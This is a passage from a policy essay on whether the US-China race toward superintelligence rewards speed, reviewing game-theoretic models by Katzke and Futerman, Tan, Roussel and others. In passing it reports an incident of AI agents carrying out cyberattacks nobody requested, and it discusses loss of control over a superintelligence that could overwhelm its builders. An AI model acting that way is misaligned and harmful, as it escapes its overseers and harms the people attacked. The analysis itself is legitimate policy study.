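The coalition fought with existing equipment and soldiers trained to use it, whereas weapons designed by a superintelligence would still have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve this by automating physical labor. Economic growth might then reach tens of percent a year, and factories could produce billions of drones. But this requires robotics to advance in time as well. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a large enough lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent too, while Amodei says only that nobody can be confident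 it wouldn't.

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined 100 million of these geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and 10 million on weapons research. He compared a nation facing a rival three years ahead to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

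In his January essay, Amodei also suggests that a state might take over another country by surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which the victim would know to fight back. AI could read most of the world's communications, pick out dissenters and shape people's opinions over months or years of daily contact. This wouldn't require robot factories, but the AI would have to be far more persuasive than today's propaganda, and the target country would have to leave its people exposed to it.

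Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts but doesn't show that a lead in models would bring military domination. He asks why model capabilities should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. The criticism is fair for the comparison with swordsmen, since Amodei doesn't explain why three years would produce a gap of centuries. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which can do damage without new factories or supply lines.

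Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND make a narrower argument, centered on cyberattacks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they warn that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a significant advantage. One example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not retaliate in kind.

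A country could find a wonder weapon without an intelligence explosion or a widening lead, even if it were only slightly ahead overall or slightly behind. Mitre and Predd treat such a weapon as a possibility to plan for, alongside slower shifts in national power, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and international instability. They caution that progress on one of these problems may make another worse.

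### Acting before rivals recover

If rivals can eventually catch up, the leading state will dominate only if it acts before they do. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be enough to secure dominance even before the state deploys them widely. They could disable older militaries by hacking, or direct small drone swarms that threatened every opposing leader. Winning would then take much less than the full industrial build-up he describes elsewhere.

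A rival that foresees this has a reason to act first. Aschenbrenner expects states to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains an irreversible lead. A state that did so would act like the declining state in Powell's model.

The rival may attack even if its fear is unfounded. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe about the technology. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a state that thinks its rival is close to being able to launch one may attack to prevent it.

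The table shows how far these arguments differ.

| Source | What keeps the follower behind | Main source of power | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | It has not yet begun its own takeoff | Superhuman strategy, hacking, persuasion and research | Long compared with takeoff |
| Aschenbrenner | Secret algorithms and secure models | Military research, hacking and robot industry | Months in a rapid explosion, otherwise one to three years |
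| Amodei | Lack of advanced chips | Drones, intelligence, surveillance and propaganda | Three years in his example |
| Mitre and Predd | Surprise | One sudden capability, such as a cyberweapon | Long enough to use it |

Evidence against one version may therefore not refute another. Quick leaks of algorithms would weaken Aschenbrenner's case more than Amodei's, while China learning to make advanced chips in quantity would weaken Amodei's more.

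### Different policies from the same belief

The belief that the winner will dominate can support more than one policy. The simplest is for one country to race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win with the support of its democratic allies, and he wants it to secure its laboratories and build its computing clusters at home.

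Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty "fanciful", for reasons that closely follow the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons and could survive some cheating by the other. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly starts a crash program could overpower everyone else. Countries would be too tempted to cheat, and too afraid of being cheated, for a treaty to hold.

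He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. But China would have no more reason to believe this guarantee than any other winner's promise of restraint. He also hopes for a lead of about two years, so that the United States could pause for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to make its systems safer.

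Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the same terms than continuing to compete. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies the offer to share AI's benefits as the new element in the plan.

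The coalition would raise the loser's prize, B, for countries that accepted its terms. They would get more than they could expect from a winner who shared nothing, so they would have less to fear from coming second. It would lower B for countries that refused, because they would face a stronger opponent and have fewer chips. The Chinese leadership might see a coalition that promotes democracy as a threat to its own survival, so the offer could look much like defeat. Amodei's June 2026 version is somewhat more accommodating. It leaves each member full authority over its own affairs and is open to less closely aligned countries that meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

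Denying chips to a rival can also be a policy in its own right. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, Amodei argued that this made export controls even more important (quoted in ChinaTalk). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called for ending all sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centers to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought this could delay China by a few years at most, and wanted democracies to spend some of that time building AI more carefully. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would instead use denial as a bargaining tool. He argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get both sides to slow down.

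Amodei became more supportive of slowing AI development during 2026. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce an agreement. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

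Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps toward them.

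He still believes in a decisive lead and says that pacing should preserve America's, but his estimate of the danger, c in the RAND model, rose. A higher estimate lowers temptation but not fear, which may be why he puts so much weight on verification and still wants to stay ahead.

Others also want to prepare for a joint slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the existing US dialogue with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

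Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund focused on AI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the 2024 forecasts and finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. This is a problem for his strategy, which needs companies to build a lead and governments to guard it.

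### Whether a winner would use its advantage

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case and gives reasons why people might not use a decisive advantage. States tend to value what they have more than what they might gain. Few would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger. Leaders may also have moral objections, disagree among themselves or doubt that their advantage is decisive.

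Some of these reasons would weaken as a lead grew. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s, and a war with the Soviet Union would have been long and bloody. A state that could disable its rival's forces with few losses would have less reason for caution. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it very hard to resist using it, although he allows that even the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone.

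Mateusz points out that most advocates of racing never explain what the winner would do next. As an extreme example of unused power, he cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have only stone-age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact. Yet no industrialized country has imposed its will on them by morally acceptable means. Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. A defeated superpower would be a much more valuable target and more dangerous to leave alone.

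The prospect of a merciful winner should reduce a government's temptation to win more than its fear of losing. A government that is sure it would never exploit a victory has less reason to want one, but it can't be as sure about its rival, so it still fears the sucker's payoff. Two governments in this position could face a trust dilemma.

### Whether the winner's own citizens would be safe

Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police who would never take part in a coup. The same machines would obey an elected leader who refused to leave office. Amodei's list of actors he worries about puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and AI companies, including his own, further down. Democracies are protected partly because a government needs many people to cooperate before it can turn its forces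 on the public, but with a drone army it might need only a handful.

Current Affairs attacks Amodei for helping to give this power to the American military under a president the magazine considers dangerous. It also calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic. Amodei's answer is to arm democracies but rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. In June 2026 he also proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and suggested giving courts or a legal review panel an off switch for those used abroad.

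Bauschard raises a more basic doubt, similar to Bostrom's, about whether the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

These objections make victory worth less to the public, but not necessarily to the officials who decide whether to race. A leader might value the powers that citizens have most reason to fear, so A could be far higher in the government's calculation than in the public's. Amodei's safeguards would narrow that difference if they became law before such systems existed. But he estimates that Congress can take several years to act, while the country of geniuses may be only a year or two away.

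## The case that racing for dominance defeats itself

A government can believe superintelligence would be decisive and still think racing for it is a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the racers' own assumptions imply that it is. In their view, a state would not want to accelerate even if its rival held back, so temptation is negative and the race is a trust dilemma.

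### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises from the advocates of racing:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
- States know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

They don't defend either premise, but they explain what the military one requires. AI capability would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project once they saw where it was heading. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

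One danger is war, since a rival may attack before it is left defenseless, as Aschenbrenner also expects. It might strike American data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of this, and they find a problem with each:

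- The rival doesn't realize what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- The rival thinks it may win. But then the race must be close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead so that the United States can pause for safety. However, a longer lead gives China more reason to attack, while a shorter one leaves less time for the pause. Espionage poses a similar problem, since stealing the results would let China keep up, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to use force.

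Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to be decisive would make it more likely and worse. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of a superpower could also overwhelm the state that built it. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of every rival system. Methods for controlling one generation might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones.

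Victory could also destroy the political system it was supposed to protect, if the few people in charge of a superintelligence turned it on their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that to prevent this, a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, which a secret crash program would not allow.

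This last danger does not fit well with the premise that states care most about survival, since a state can survive the end of its democracy. It also may not deter the officials who would hold the new power, whereas war and loss of control threaten them too.

### How dangerous the race has to be

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the payoffs R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps T and S, but the intended game is clear from the text. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

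Katzke and Futerman don't derive their payoffs, but a simple model reproduces them. Suppose a state values survival at 10, whether through peace or victory, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. Let *q* be the chance that the winner of a race avoids war, keeps control of its AI and preserves its political system. Then R is 10, T is 10*q*, P is 5*q* because each racer has an even chance of winning, and S is 0. These match their numbers when *q* is 0.2, which means the winner has a little less than a 60 percent chance of escaping each of the three dangers.

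The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint is then *q* / (2 − *q*). It is 11 percent when *q* is 0.2, 33 percent when *q* is 0.5, and 82 percent when *q* is 0.9. The game is a trust dilemma in all three cases, but it becomes much harder to solve as the race becomes safer.

Katzke and Futerman's own example is one of the hard cases. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. The United States goes ahead because a 10 percent risk of disaster is better than a 20 percent risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. They use the example to explain why a rational state might gamble with human survival, but it also implies that verification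 must be very good unless the danger is well above 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Inspection works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the economy does not depend on it. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centers that other countries could observe from outside.

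They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Commercial AI is also hard to separate from work toward superintelligence. Coding agents sold to ordinary customers can help build the next generation of AI, so an inspector who finds a large data center still has to find out what it is used for.

### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put more weight on the simplest objection to racing, that a country might lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. The other two risks are war and loss of control.

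They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would launch a preventive war, because leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and a government seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centers over research that looks harmless. The risk would be higher if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

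A race could also lead to war in other ways. Military AI would leave governments less time to think in a crisis, and a country falling behind might automate decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no comparable way to measure AI, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Racing would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

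A government that does not believe in superintelligence is less likely to attack a rival's program, but also less likely to guard against losing control of its own.

Rendall and colleagues want governments to share solutions for aligning AI with human goals, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make a race less deadly and could signal goodwill. But it could also make racing more attractive, because in the RAND model temptation increases as the danger falls.

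### The four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure the danger and the prize on the same scale. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and four variables affect the choice:

- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states pay. It can be larger than 1, so catastrophe can cost more than victory is worth.
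- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, even a small lead makes victory likely.

A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a winner that paused has no such risk. The 15 percent figure comes from expert surveys, including a 2023 survey of AI experts in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. Those estimates are for AI in general, though, so they don't show how much danger racing adds.

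The pause in the model is also milder than the moratorium the paper advocates, because one of the states still eventually wins, but safely. The model therefore compares a dangerous contest with a perfectly safe one, which favors the pause.

The model produces four strategic "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race, even if both recognize the danger.
- In Trust, the states face a trust dilemma.
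- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two evenly matched states, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses when

C > 0.5 × (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

Pausing is the best response even to a rival that races when

C > 0.5 × (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

The states are in Preemption below both thresholds, in Trust between them, and in Safe Harmony above both. The table applies these formulas to the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues examine. The last column assumes that uncontrolled superintelligence is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2) and shows how sure a state must be that its rival will pause.

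| Evenly matched states | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony | Confidence needed at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 | 79% |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 | 42% |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 | 6% |

When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning. The harm from a catastrophe then needs to be only about half as large to make a mutual pause stable. A pause is also easier to reach, because a state needs to be only 42 percent confident that its rival will pause too, down from 79 percent. Greater uncertainty helps even more, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

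A large American lead in capability could make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states moved at the same pace (Δ = 0.2). Both race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard keeps racing. Both pause only when C is above 3.6. If W falls to 0.7, the laggard is willing to pause once C exceeds about 2.2.

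Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see C as larger. They cite warnings from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. In a 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But official concern can fade. According to Rendall and colleagues, staff cuts in early 2025 removed most of the US government's AI employees, including some who worked on safety.

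### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

An essay from August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, makes a similar case with a simpler model. It responds to the view that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, so both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains V with probability 1 − *d*, and causes a catastrophe costing everyone D with probability *d*. Temptation is therefore

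(1 − *d*)V − *d*D,

which is negative when *d* > V / (V + D). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the danger must exceed 50 percent to produce a trust dilemma. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

The algebra is correct, and the threshold does not include L, which measures how bad it would be to lose the race. In this model, the prospect of a terrible loss therefore can't create a prisoner's dilemma by itself, though people who reject cooperation often stress it.

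Fear can still make the two sides race. When both build, each has an even chance of coming first, so fear is (1 − *d*)(V + L) / 2. Suppose V is 1, D is 9 and the danger is 20 percent. If L is 1, a state should hold back when it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as catastrophe (L = 9), it needs to be 80 percent confident. Trust is also difficult when the danger is just above the threshold. At 11 percent, with L back at 1, a state needs to be 90 percent confident.

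The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. It shows that an agreement could be stable, an important answer to those who say every state would cheat, but it does not show that two suspicious governments would reach one.

Its evidence about beliefs is also limited. It notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. These are company leaders, but a treaty would depend on presidents and party secretaries. A president who puts the danger at 2 percent is in a trust dilemma only if catastrophe seems more than 49 times as bad as victory is good.

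Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This result can't settle the dispute, because the critics reject the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

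### Doubtful leaders and determined rivals

Leaders may accept that superintelligence would be decisive but doubt that it would be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman are right that losing control of such a system would be disastrous, but that doesn't make losing control likely. A government that trusts its engineers can believe that superintelligence could defeat any army and would still be easy to control.

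Others may believe the danger is real and race anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they considered falling behind unacceptable. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

A cautious state also removes little of the danger if its rival keeps racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with evenly matched states and σ at 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race and zero if both pause. If only one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 percent. Pausing alone therefore cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points.

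### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a state might rationally deploy AGI even when it expects to be worse off than if nobody did. In this model, the first state to deploy pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the state gains its value, V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

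- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region."

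Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 500. A state prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader can expect −30 and the follower −100, so each state wants to deploy first. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 262.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. Greater danger doesn't make states deploy in more cases, but it makes them expect a loss in more of the cases where they do.

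Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can stay safe. The more damage a nuclear war would do, therefore, the stronger the reason a state needs to strike first. In an AI race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. A version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business" for both sides.

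The danger can even encourage haste if each state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π for oneself − π for the rival)

If a state expects its own AGI to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the premium in this example is 50. That exceeds the investment cost of 10, so the state would rather deploy first even if AGI had no economic or military value. The premium increases with D.

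Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require the leader to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To match the full loss to both states, the deposit would have to be 2D, an amount Tan admits nobody could pay. Governments could also share the prize, so that a state loses less by following.

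Recent warnings have drawn mixed responses. Amodei called for slower progress after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, but Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration still cited the risk of falling behind competitors.

### What separates the two camps

Tan attributes the difference from RAND's model to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider states that can still choose whether to race, and find that enough shared danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan considers a race already under way, in which each state expects its rival to continue.

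Tan's payoffs also describe a trust dilemma if the states can still wait together. In the worked example, each state gets 0 if both wait, and a state that deploys while its rival waits gets −30. If both rush to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each can expect −65. A state that waits while its rival deploys gets −100. A state should therefore wait if it is more than 54 percent confident that its rival will wait too.

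Doubling D lowers the required confidence to 21 percent, because the states gain more if both wait. Tan's conclusion about warning shots is therefore too strong. A disaster that made both governments see AI as more dangerous could persuade a state to wait if it was unsure whether its rival would deploy, though not if it was certain its rival would. The saviour premium raises the required confidence. If D is 500 and each state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the required confidence rises from 54 to 67 percent.

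The camps therefore disagree most about whether a rival's restraint is still possible, how large the danger is compared with the prize, and whether a state thinks its own AI would be safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that only racing is stable when shared risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between.

The evidence that China is already racing to superintelligence is weak. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of such a race in China's public statements and conduct, and nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has loosened controls on some advanced chips. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53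 billion. The announcement is evidence of one company's goals, but much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would refuse a joint pause.

If restraint is still possible, verification is more useful early than late. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from deployment, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, a lagging state could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first. Katzke and Futerman's solution would therefore work best before either government believed the other was close to deployment.

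## The case that AI leads fade before they become decisive

Katzke, Futerman and Tan all start from the premise that coming first would be worth far more than coming second. Other critics of the race reject that premise. They expect AI to change economies and armies profoundly, but they think several countries will share in the change before any one country can turn an early lead into control over the rest. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports a similar view from the economist Jason Furman, who thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas, while AI that goes rogue will be everyone's problem.

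### Ding's diffusion theory

The historical argument comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarizes the book as arguing that long-run growth comes from the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they eventually change most of the economy. The country that gains most is the one that adopts them fastest and most widely, which may not be the one that invented them. Ding argues against the theory of leading sectors, in which a country rises by being first in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits.

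One of Ding's cases is Britain in the First Industrial Revolution. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says the real driver was the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanization through the whole British economy. Accounts of the period often focus instead on cotton textiles, the fastest-growing industry. Britain's productivity stayed above that of France and the Netherlands because British firms were better at adopting advances in iron and metalworking on a large scale.

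Britons made many of the famous inventions themselves, but these took a long time to have much effect. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and in 1800 British industry still got more power from water than from steam. French inventors were also productive. In 1799 Nicolas-Louis Robert patented a machine that made paper in a continuous sheet, and within about five years the English engineer Bryan Donkin had built a version that worked commercially. Ding emphasizes that Britain had a large pool of mechanics who could build, install and repair machines, whereas France was stronger at training a small technical elite.

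Britain is an imperfect test of the theory because it was ahead in both invention and adoption. Ding's case from the Second Industrial Revolution separates the two better. Germany led in chemicals, the most scientifically advanced new industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing.

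On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said his book is about how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, produced a lead in productivity. He said the book doesn't try to explain fully why Britain became a great power.

A lead in productivity can still become a military one. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain sent an iron steamship against China's wooden war junks, and China had nothing comparable. The slow diffusion of technology among European rivals did not protect China, which had adopted very little of it. The United States and China are both adopting AI, so they are more like Britain and France, but Ding's theory doesn't imply that every country will keep up.

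Ding's argument changes what a government should race for. In RAND's model, A goes to the country that develops AGI first. If Ding is right, the largest gains go to the country that adopts it best, so a country could develop AGI second and still gain more than its rival. Developing AGI a few months before a rival would then be worth little, even if the eventual gap between good and bad adopters were large.

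### Institutions as speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products and from people and firms deciding to use those products. Each step has its own limit on speed, and a better model raises only the first limit. They therefore expect economic and social transformation to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probability for it.

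Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a confusing word for something they compared to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in acknowledging what AI might do. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still hold that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will.

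Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Unlike many critics of AI hype, they also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by allowing more of it to take place in computer simulations. If so, the delay is partly a policy choice, and countries will differ in how quickly they remove it. A government that reformed its hospitals, schools and regulators might gain more than one that built a slightly better model.

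Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This matters for the race because a country that comes second can adopt only models it can buy, copy or build. Slow adoption in the leading country would not help a follower that had no access to good models.

The argument about institutions is more convincing for economic dominance than for military surprise. A hospital system has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, but an intelligence agency could use a new hacking tool without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. The wonder weapon that Mitre and Predd describe would need only one organization willing to use it. An army that wanted to replace its tanks with autonomous drones would face much longer delays in procurement, training, and manufacturing.

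### Triolo on the zero-sum race

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, criticizes Washington in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 article in The Cairo Review. He traces the zero-sum picture of the race partly to an idea from AI safety research, that governments could control AI by controlling computing power. The idea was at first meant to prevent misuse by anyone. Triolo argues that around 2021 and 2022 its supporters came to focus on China, which they feared would reach AGI first and use it to gain advantages they never specified. The United States introduced sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022.

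Triolo thinks the policy does large, definite harm in pursuit of a speculative prize. He puts the damage to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and says China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. The controls also did not stop DeepSeek from releasing advanced models. He expects the pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic chip production grows, and he sees China's long-term energy planning as a major advantage in deploying AI at scale.

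He also objects that American officials consider how China might use AI against others but ignore how it could benefit people in China, such as by improving health care. He writes that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because an army can use a general-purpose model whatever its developer intended, and the developer may have little say if the government asks for it.

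Triolo warns that the race could lead to war even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Like Katzke and Futerman, he fears attacks on data centers, but he thinks uncertainty about how close a rival is to AGI could be enough to provoke one. If Beijing thought American companies were about to build AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Both governments might also concentrate computing power in one or two favored companies, which would become obvious targets.

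His proposals include talks between the two governments about AGI, the inclusion of Chinese companies in the industry's safety forums, and the open release of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Open weights would raise the loser's prize, B, because a follower could use the leader's models. Terrorists and criminals could use them too, and The Cairo Review essay itself acknowledges that some Chinese models lacked safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction. If that danger existed whatever pace the two states chose, it would leave both worse off by lowering all four payoffs equally, but it would not change temptation or fear.

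In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also questions whether the first to cross the finish line wins a permanent advantage, while accepting that the competition is real. A writer for the Lowy Institute doubts that there is a finish line. The writer argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind that they could probably follow an American breakthrough, so the United States could not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. The writer makes an exception for an immediately decisive advantage.

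### Smaller prizes for speed

These arguments all imply that the second country keeps much of the benefit. Let *s* be the share of the winner's prize that the loser receives, so that B = *s*A. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, fear is then

(0.5 − x)(1 − *s*)A,

and temptation is the same amount minus the danger cost, c. As *s* approaches 1, fear disappears and temptation falls to −c. The prisoner's dilemma ends when

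*s* > 1 − c / [(0.5 − x)A].

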